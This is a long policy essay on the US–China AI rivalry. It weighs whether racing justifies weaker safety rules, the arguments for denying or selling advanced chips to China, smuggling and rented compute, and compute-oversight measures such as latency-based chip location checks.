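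By the time companies commented on the 2025 AI Action Plan, they could cite China to justify almost any request. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal, including those for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also wrote that state AI laws could "undermine" national security. Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. Even Anthropic, which requested mandatory testing, asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage might drive developers abroad.

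The plan that followed had "Winning the Race" in its title. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) observes that the plan extended the government's influence over the whole AI industry, mainly in the name of that race, and so brought American policy closer to the Chinese model. That should worry the free-market groups that also invoke the race to argue against regulation.

### What "winning" would mean

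Winning the AI race could mean building AGI first, selling the most AI, using it most widely in the economy or having the best-equipped armed forces. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning looks like, and Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the term "race" a misnomer.

The case for giving up safety rules to stay ahead of China depends on gaining a decisive advantage, one that China can't soon reverse. If China could catch up in a few months anyway, giving up the rules would achieve little. Abiri argues that China could catch up this quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the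 gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Ideas spread through published research, openly released models, theft and researchers who change jobs.

These figures are old for this field, and they probably exaggerate how close the two countries were, because a test can't show a large gap between the best models when they all score near full marks. The general pattern seems to have lasted, since oiip's *The Great AI Game* (Vienna, July 2026) reports that open models still catch up with the leaders within months.

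But a narrow lead doesn't clearly favour Abiri's conclusion. A developer that is two months ahead may feel that it can't spend a month on testing, which a developer two years ahead could easily do. Evidence that China is close behind could therefore make the argument against safety rules more persuasive to people who already believe there is a race.

The central disagreement is over whether a short lead could become permanent. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that within months no rival can catch up with the leader. Others think that spies would soon copy the breakthrough, or that nuclear powers could still defend themselves against a more advanced rival. Rendall and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report both views and treat the question as open. Abiri grants that giving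 up some safety might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

American policy is itself inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, as it did for Nvidia's H200s. Officials would be unlikely to do that if they believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world. Loosening the controls makes more sense if they think of winning as market share.

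### Whether China is in the same race

Chinese leaders treat AI as a competition. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in its core technologies, and in 2025 he called it a strategic technology. Gao Wen, a Chinese computer scientist, described AI in *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition between major powers. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast said the Chinese government was very much motivated by the idea of winning the technology race.

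There is much less evidence that China is racing to AGI. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies but did not give whoever had them first a permanent victory. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money to spend on it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

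Abiri warns that outsiders have to infer what Beijing wants from public statements and successive drafts of its rules. These are weak evidence of secret intentions, since a government hoping to surprise its rival would be unlikely to announce it. Large projects are harder to hide, and Transformer finds no sign that the state is gathering the country's computing power in one place, as a serious national AGI project would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. They conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence but might start if Americans convinced it that a race was under way.

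The premise that there is a race with China is true if "race" means broad rivalry over technology, but poorly supported if it means a sprint to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the sprint a dangerous fiction. That criticism is fair given China's known plans, but it applies less well to the general rivalry, which Xi himself has described in terms similar to a race.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues in one passage that the race to AGI that clearly exists is mostly between American companies. A guest on 80,000 Hours doubted that an engineer at Google DeepMind wakes up thinking about Baidu, because the competition that matters is with Anthropic and OpenAI. This weakens the argument against safety rules, since a federal rule would bind all three companies equally and none would lose ground to its closest rivals. Such a rule might even help a company that wanted to test its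 models more carefully but feared that the others would not wait.

### Whether rules slow America and not China

China has AI safety rules, though some opponents of such rules say it has none. Since 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot ERNIE, according to Abiri, who takes the example from Ó hÉigeartaigh. The AI Now Institute adds that China has passed data protection laws and taken antitrust action against its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

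It is reasonable to claim that Chinese rules slow frontier research less than strict American ones would, even though China regulates AI a good deal. China's rules are mainly about political content and apply to products for the public, so a company may be able to keep training a model while it waits for permission to release it. Beijing also softened its 2023 rules before they took effect, dropping a plan to license every service in advance. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law, argues that this lenience may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. She also thinks officials used China's antitrust campaign to push companies towards AI and other core technologies, which may have helped China in the race.

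It remains to be shown that American rules would cause much delay. Abiri's evidence that good regulation can speed up innovation is weaker than the article's confident tone suggests:

- A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the usual approval time by 40%.
- The median time for American regulators to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.
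- IBM says that new data standards cut the time it spends clearing outside data for use by 58%.
- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help the market grow.

The first two cases compare fast regulation with slow regulation, but a company that needs no approval doesn't wait at all. IBM was reporting on its own internal programme. The survey concerned digital assets, although Abiri offers it as early evidence about AI. A review of 58 studies of environmental rules is more relevant, but the companies in it were not trying to stay a few months ahead of a rival. The ERNIE case counts against Abiri's argument, because it shows that a rule can delay a leading model by half a year. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules cause harmful delay.

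How much a safety law reduces the American lead over China depends on what companies can do while they wait. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law delays every release by two weeks. If a company can train its next model while an auditor examines the last one, the lead shrinks by two weeks in total. If it can't start training until the audit ends, the delays add up to 24 weeks after twelve releases, nearly the whole lead. California's SB 53 is closer to the first case, since it doesn't make companies wait for approval.

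Some rules may protect a lead over China. SB 1047's duty to guard models against theft is one, because a stolen model can erase that lead faster than audits would by slowing developers down. Someone worried mainly about China might support that duty and oppose the bill's others.

### Whether chips hold China back

Reported comments from a Chinese developer support the second premise of the argument for export controls. In a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

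Abiri nevertheless doubts that controls can preserve a lead, citing DeepSeek, which in January 2025 matched one of OpenAI's best models with restricted chips and only about $6 million in training costs, though the full cost of development was probably much higher. But this shows only that clever engineers can do a lot with few chips, and controls can still slow China without stopping it. DeepSeek might have done more with better chips, and American companies can copy efficient methods and run them on far more hardware.

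The third premise is harder to judge. Nvidia expected new restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025, and controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. That industry may come too late to matter if AGI arrives within a few years, but if the race lasts for decades, it could matter more than the delay that controls initially impose on China. The argument for controls is therefore strongest if the race is short. The same is true of the argument against safety rules, because a delay of a few weeks for testing matters less in a long race.

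Officials have also extended the argument from chips to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), though it later lifted them. At about the same time, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released powerful models that anyone could download. Anthropic had long supported the kind of controls that the government placed on its models.

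### The military value of a lead

The best reply to the critics is that the rivalry is real whether or not anyone is racing to AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says that China has spent a decade developing a policy of "military-civil fusion", which quickly moves technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. The American military is doing something similar and used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran. Better AI could help either side gather intelligence, plan operations and attack computer networks. Even a one-year lead would be useful if a war broke out during that year.

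This reply answers the objection that China isn't trying to build superintelligence, and it gives supporters of chip controls a reason that doesn't depend on AGI. It gives opponents of safety rules less support. Military strength depends on what the armed forces can use, so delaying a commercial chatbot by two weeks would rarely affect it. Commanders also have their own reasons to want testing, because a system that fails or turns against them under attack is worse than having none.

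Abiri's main objection is that if each country drops safeguards because it fears the other, both end up more exposed to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and systems that nobody controls. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation". The argument works best for dangers that cross borders or that a country's own companies might create, and is less convincing for an advantage that only one side can use, such as better military planning.

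Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: that the other side wins, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of the winning system. They quote a 2025 warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind. Some people who believe in the race evidently also fear it. Two of the warning's three authors were Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission, and Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that January that "America Must Win the AI War".

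### Spending a lead on safety

Some people argue that the United States should race ahead in AI for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the country "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe. The country could also negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar proposal that year, in which democracies would restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer them a share of AI's benefits if they cooperated.

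Someone can consistently support both chip controls and safety rules, on the reasoning that controls lengthen the US lead over China and developers use some of that time for testing. The same person can also oppose a pause by one country alone. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, while his 2026 call to "pace" AI included global cooperation.

Rendall and colleagues raise objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. China might attack before the United States gained a decisive advantage. It might also refuse the agreement, leaving the United States to choose between giving up and trying to overthrow the Chinese government. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. The plan also assumes that American leaders would want to use the lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown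 little interest in doing so.

Aschenbrenner's plan also needs a stopping rule. Its supporters can say that it is too soon to slow down if the lead is small, and that racing works if the lead is large. Unless they name in advance how many months of lead are enough and who will decide when to use them to slow down, the slowdown may never happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that a race to AGI has begun. If they are right, there may still be time to negotiate before anyone has a lead.

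Racing may also make agreement harder. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that the wider American effort to slow China, including its chip restrictions, has upset progress towards a global safety framework.

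In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, although neither country was close to a decisive lead. The agreement is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument, because a channel for talks doesn't limit what either side may build. His supporters could also say China agreed to talk because it was behind.

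## Denial or dependence: the dispute over selling chips to China

The race argument for export controls assumes that withholding chips hurts China more than it hurts the United States. People who agree that America must stay ahead disagree about this. Some want to deny China advanced AI chips, while others want to sell it enough of them to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

### The two arguments

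The denial argument makes three claims:

1. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own needs.
2. More chips would give it more capable AI and stronger armed forces.
3. The United States can enforce its controls well enough to keep most of the chips out.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor Washington could control in the AI competition. He helped design the 2022 chip export controls in the Biden White House and now heads national security at Anthropic.

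The dependence argument also makes three claims:

1. China will get the computing power it needs anyway.
2. Chinese developers who buy American chips keep building on American technology.
3. When American companies lose Chinese sales, the money and the developers go to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

This argument became prominent only recently. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), no major technology company suggested giving China leading American hardware when commenting on the AI Action Plan in March 2025. By late July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had persuaded Trump to let the company resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market.

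| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China can't make enough chips | Full factories and long waits | Spare capacity or idle chips |
| More chips mean more AI and military capability | Chinese labs delay models when they lose computing power | Labs with few chips match the leaders |
| Controls are enforceable | Access falls when officials tighten the rules | Chips keep arriving in large numbers |
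| China will get computing power anyway | Chinese output replaces the chips America withholds | China's total falls when sales stop |
| Sales keep developers on American technology | Firms that own both kinds of chip keep writing for Nvidia's | Those firms move their code to Chinese chips |
| Lost sales strengthen Huawei | Huawei expands with Nvidia's former customers while Nvidia cuts back | Nvidia grows anyway, or Huawei can't fill its orders |

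### How many chips China makes

According to the market research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, as Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) reports. That gave it 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and had 28%. Alibaba's chip unit had 7%, and Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon had between 3% and 5% each, as Impacto Castex's *Nvidia cae al 34% del mercado de chips de IA en China* reports.

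These numbers don't fit some of Huang's claims. In *Jensen Huang* (April 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year. "A ton," Huang said. "Millions." But even if Huawei shipped as many chips in the second half of 2025 as in the first half of 2026, its total for 2025 would be about 900,000. IDC counts only shipments to Chinese data centres, so Huang may have been counting something else, but he didn't say what.

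Huang also said that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before export controls "banned Nvidia out of China", the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports. Its share has fallen, and an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put it at 55% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. But in early 2026 Nvidia still sold more AI chips in China than any other company. Its Chinese revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, after the controls began, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%, according to The Wire China.

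Supporters of controls exaggerate too. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies produced far more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude", or about a hundred times as many. A hundred times Huawei's output in the first half of 2026 is 57 million chips. Even if Nvidia had earned its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion for two quarters, it would have had to sell that many chips for about $4,000 each. A Malaysian data centre project for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cost more than $2.5 billion for some 36,000 Nvidia chips, or about $70,000 per chip including the project's other costs. Chhabra was citing official testimony from June 2025, and the gap was probably much smaller than a hundredfold even then.

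Computing power is also hard to estimate from shipment figures. Patel said Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, but IDC didn't say which Nvidia models it had counted or whether its total included smuggled chips.

The evidence still supports the claim that China is short of advanced chips. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei can link hundreds of weaker chips into a system that rivals Nvidia's on some measures, but one such system costs $8 million and uses more of the scarce chip supply. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the country's chips still lagged behind America's.

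The shortage may ease. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and less than 15% before the controls, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who oppose the controls. But only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and China can't legally buy them. Chhabra says this is why China struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers.

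### Whether American chips add to China's supply or replace Huawei's

The blogger Zvi, who owns Nvidia shares, complains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang's claims conflict. Huang says that China has all the chips it needs, but also that American sales will determine which technology China builds on.

The two statements are compatible if every Nvidia chip replaces an equivalent amount of Huawei computing power. China's total computing power would then stay the same, but more of it would come from American chips. Patel asked why Huang thought the replacement would be exact when Huawei's chips were worse. Huang answered that Chinese companies "use twice as many".

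That answer works only if Huawei can make twice as many. Suppose Chinese companies want the equivalent of three million H200s a year and Chinese factories can make one million. If Nvidia sells them another million, China's total doubles and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Nvidia's sales start to displace Huawei's only when supply catches up with demand. SMIC's factories are full and buyers are waiting a year, so China seems far from that point, and most chips sold to it now would add to its computing power.

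Huang's argument about energy has the same problem, because China's energy advantage strengthens the case for denying it chips for as long as chips are scarce. Huang said that China had so much cheap electricity, and so many empty data centres with power already connected, that it could make up for weak chips by using more of them. Chhabra agrees about the electricity. China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. But Patel pointed out that a country with idle power and empty buildings can put every extra chip to use.

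Licence records suggest that demand is high. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to House committee figures reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell. Hardly any of the approved chips had shipped by July, and Beijing later withheld permission for about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to enter the mainland.

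### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies have got around the controls mainly by legal means. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The US government can close a legal route by changing the rules, but it has to catch smugglers one at a time.

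Nobody knows how much smuggling there is, and the 7% figure is one think tank's forecast. The Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. ByteDance's Malaysian project cost about the same, so the alleged scheme may have involved tens of thousands of chips, which is a lot for one case but a small fraction of what Nvidia sold openly in China.

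The history of the controls suggests that companies find ways around them and that officials then tighten them, often late. When the first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei in 2019, suppliers kept selling to it by arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. Officials extended the rules to foreign-made goods the following year. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia designed chips just below the limits, and officials took a year to ban them. Supporters of denial can accept such delays if they mainly want to slow China down, but not if they hope to cut it off completely.

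### What Chinese models show

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the United States was "many years ahead of China in our ability to make chips", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The head of Google DeepMind said at the same meeting that China's technology was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Both can be right, since Amodei was talking about making chips. But if China is years behind in making chips and only months behind in AI, chips may matter less than supporters of denial think.

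Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese developers still have access to American chips, and that these developers copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports that in 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology and said it had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips. If he is right, Moonshot's success is weak evidence of what a company can do without American chips, and export controls on chips alone can't preserve an American lead.

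Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's 2025 model shows the controls failed, whether the company did without American chips or obtained them despite the ban. But the controls may have slowed the company without stopping it, an objection that also applies to Abiri's similar point about DeepSeek. A better test is what happens when Chinese companies lose computing power. After the November rule, Tencent's president told investors that "it sets everyone back in China" and that the company's next generation of models could take longer. He had little reason to alarm shareholders, so his statement is fairly good evidence that computing power matters.

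There is less direct evidence about the armed forces. Licences to supply Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD covered more than 30% of the approved chips, though few chips had shipped. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have military backing, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. That doesn't show that the army would use the chips, and Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military buys its products.

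Patel argued that a Chinese company with more computing power might have been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had just announced the model and given American companies early access so that they could repair the flaws. Huang replied that the chips needed to train Mythos were ordinary and that China already had plenty of them. Huang may be right about training, but a government that wanted to attack other countries would also need chips to run the model, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang proposed that the United States and China agree on what not to use AI for. Zvi supports such talks but points out that Huang offered no way to check whether China was keeping its word.

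### Whether sales keep China on American technology

Nvidia's strength lies partly in its software, which developers around the world have learned to use. Patel doubted that this would tie China to American chips, since China had bought plenty of Teslas and iPhones and still built its own car and smartphone industries. Huang replied that developers can't switch as easily as drivers can change car brands, and that half of all AI developers were in China. He compared Nvidia's position to the x86 processor design's, which has lasted because switching is so much work. But Patel had pointed out earlier that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

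In China's market, American chips seem to slow the move to Chinese ones but not prevent it. Alibaba orders Nvidia chips, yet more than 650 outside customers use Alibaba's own chips through its cloud service, according to Exame. DeepSeek has published software that helps other developers move their code to Huawei's chips. A company can also train a model on Nvidia hardware and then run it on Chinese chips to answer users' questions.

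The Chinese government does not want to depend on American chips. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy the H20, and the country's internet regulator later banned all purchases of Nvidia chips. The word "addicted" recalled the opium that foreign powers had forced China to import in the nineteenth century. Lutnick presumably meant to reassure Americans, but his remark undermined the policy he was defending.

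Chhabra answers the addiction argument by saying that China buys foreign technology only until it can replace it. He says this happened with 5G mobile networks, where foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese companies were strong enough to push them out. Supporters of dependence can answer that Beijing learned not to rely on American chips because of American export controls. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, a policy of dependence works only if China is willing to buy, and Beijing has been turning chips away.

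### Lost sales and Huawei's growth

The claim about lost revenue currently looks weak for Nvidia. The company reported $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue in November 2026, the same month its interim chief said it would no longer sell H200s in China, according to International Business Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*. Huang has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion, less than half of that quarter's revenue. The loss could matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

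The Internet Governance Project concludes that export controls hurt America more than China. It cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that controls since 2010 have cut the stock market value of the affected American companies by $158 billion and that of the Chinese targets by $18 billion. But the controls were never meant to lower Chinese share prices, and the figures don't measure how much computing power China has lost.

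Huawei has clearly gained customers, but SMIC's factories are nearly full, so more orders can't quickly lead to more chips. The orders can still raise prices and help fund research and new factories, which would help Huawei over several years. When the November rule came out, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%. Investors seemed to expect the controls to hold back China's AI companies now and help its chipmakers later. One day's trading proves little, but the rest of the evidence supports the same conclusion.

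### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would protect only a few technologies, but strictly. The phrase reassured allies and companies that most trade with China would continue, and it matched Biden's instruction to his staff to "be surgical".

The yard comparison fits the original design, which controlled the most powerful chips and left ordinary ones alone. It stops fitting as computing advances, because a yard has a fixed boundary. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export rules under Biden, told The Wire China that officials had to keep updating the line as their information changed. They added weaker chips to the controls in 2023 and advanced memory in 2024. In January 2025, the AI diffusion rule extended licensing to most of the world. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's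 last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Nvidia called that rule "sweeping overreach".

In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". His own goal thus also supported broader controls, since it would justify restricting nearly any technology that helps China catch up.

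### Nuclear weapons, uranium and pickup trucks

At Davos, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He added that it was like bragging that Boeing had made the casings, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Huang called this "lunacy" when Patel repeated it to him.

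The remark about casings, aimed at the dependence argument, is the better part of the comparison. It makes the fair point that if a product is dangerous enough, it is no comfort that some of it is American. The rest fits chips badly. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, and a single one can destroy a city. Chips can run a weapons program or a shopping site, do nothing without software and engineers, and matter only in large numbers. China also already makes AI chips, so an American refusal to sell can't keep it from having them.

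Patel then compared chips to enriched uranium, which Huang called a "lousy analogy", though it is closer than the first one. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and the amount and degree of enrichment both matter, much as the number and power of chips do. Governments also sell it for peaceful use under licence and inspection, so the analogy would suggest controlled sales of chips rather than a ban. But nobody knows how many chips it takes to make a dangerous AI system, whereas physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. Inspectors can also check for enriched material more easily than they can check what someone is computing.

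An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that commercial chip sales were no more of a threat than sales of jetliners and pickup trucks, which also have military uses. The comparison is weak because a truck doesn't help anyone find flaws in thousands of computer systems. Huang told Patel that the case against selling chips would apply equally to memory chips and electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the equipment for making the most advanced memory. Officials already distinguish between versions of a general-purpose product, so the fact that chips have many uses doesn't settle which ones America should sell.

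### The arms-sale review

Supporters of the House version of the AI Overwatch Act compare its 30-day review to the one Congress has applied to major arms sales since 1976. Under that system, the president notifies Congress of a proposed sale, which Congress can block with a joint resolution. The comparison is accurate about the procedure and rests on the reasonable idea that elected representatives should hear beforehand about exports that could strengthen a foreign army.

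The comparison with weapons describes the chip trade less well. Arms usually go to friendly governments in a limited number of large deals, whereas most chips go to companies for commercial use. The United States also doesn't sell weapons to China, so treating AI chips like weapons would mean banning their sale there, not just reviewing it.

The record of arms sales also suggests that Congress would rarely succeed in blocking chip sales. The president can veto a joint resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Congress failed to override him. The review would mostly create delay and publicity. Publicity can matter, since the licence records that the House committee released drew immediate criticism. The comparison with arms sales fits the Senate version less well because that version has no blocking resolution.

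### Two meanings of "America First"

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have barred chipmakers from exporting advanced chips to China and certain other countries unless they certified that American buyers had already had the chance to buy them. The Senate included the measure in its version of that year's defence bill, but the final law left it out.

Supporters could call this literally "America First". The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that Huang should explain in public why Nvidia wanted to "favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies" that needed its chips. Huang claimed the same principle, saying that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but that Nvidia must also be able to compete around the world. He later asked Patel,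 "Now, am I in the United States?" Huang was counting Nvidia, the seller, among the Americans who should come first, whereas Warren meant the buyers of chips.

They disagree partly about whether a sale to China leaves an American customer without chips. Nvidia maintained that it didn't. Zvi argues that it must, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply and an American company could have used any chip that goes to China. He is right if the same factories could make chips for either market and American data centres have the electricity to run more of them. But where power is the limit, as Huang says it is, an extra chip might go unused.

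The GAIN AI Act also fit poorly with the argument for denying China chips. It would have let companies sell to China once Americans had bought all they wanted, which makes no sense if the chips are like nuclear weapons. Its supporters could reply that American demand was so high that the sales to China would never happen. In that case, they could have achieved much of what denial requires by arguing for "America First", without having to prove that the chips were dangerous.

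### Beijing's description of the controls

Chinese officials deny that the controls are about security. On 17 November 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Washington had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and abused export controls to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its laws to other countries' business. The commerce ministry said the same day that the rule broke an understanding between the two presidents. It asked for talks and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

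Together, the statements perform all four of Entman's functions. They present disrupted trade as the problem, an inflated idea of security as the cause, Washington as a bully, and consultation as the remedy. Neither ministry used the word "containment" in these statements, but Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, spoke of a "policy of technological containment" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

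Parts of this description are accurate. The rule does apply to data centres outside the United States, and American officials have said openly that they want to hold China back. Chhabra asked how America could keep China behind "for as long as possible". Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead also goes beyond stopping specific military uses. But the charge that security is only a pretext is too strong, because China channels commercial AI into its armed forces. Beijing also restricts exports for strategic reasons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

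Beijing's complaint that the United States is denying Chinese companies their legitimate rights is also in tension with its own refusal to let in the H200s. The two are consistent if China wants access to American chips only until it no longer needs them. The scholar who advises the government expressed a similar view when he called the American curbs "a window period to grow ourselves". Chhabra and Huang would both recognise that plan, but Chhabra concludes from it that America should stop selling, while Huang concludes that America should make its chips too useful for China to give up.

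## Compute oversight as smuggling control, surveillance or a back door

Officials need to know where chips go and who uses them, whether the United States withholds chips from China or sells it a limited number. Supporters of compute oversight call it smuggling control and critics call it surveillance or a back door, but the two sides are often talking about different measures.

### Four measures

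| Measure | What it reveals or permits | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | That a developer is training a model above a set size, and often how it tests and protects the model | A government agency |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who is renting computing power, and how much | The cloud provider, and the government if the law requires the provider to pass it on |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's owner, the chipmaker or the government, depending on the design |
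| Remote disabling | The power to stop a chip or limit what it does | Whoever holds the controls, including anyone who steals them |

Reporting, customer checks and location verification provide information. Only remote disabling gives someone power over another person's machine.

The measures also catch different things. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass any location check because they are where they should be. Only a customer check would find the company, and it might get past that by renting through a subsidiary with another name. Smuggling a chip into China involves no foreign cloud provider, so only a location check or a physical inspection would reveal that the chip was missing.

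Customer checks are already spreading. Under the November 2026 export rule, whether a data centre needs a licence can depend on where its large customers have their headquarters, so operators have to check. Nvidia has also told cloud providers to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business on new contracts, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The report's sources said Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, and the company has not confirmed it.

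### How a delay check bounds distance

Location verification need not involve satellites. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply in 10 milliseconds. The signal can have covered at most 2,000 km in that time, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the round trip to a chip there would take almost 20 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could reach a chip at most 1,500 km away and return in 10 milliseconds.

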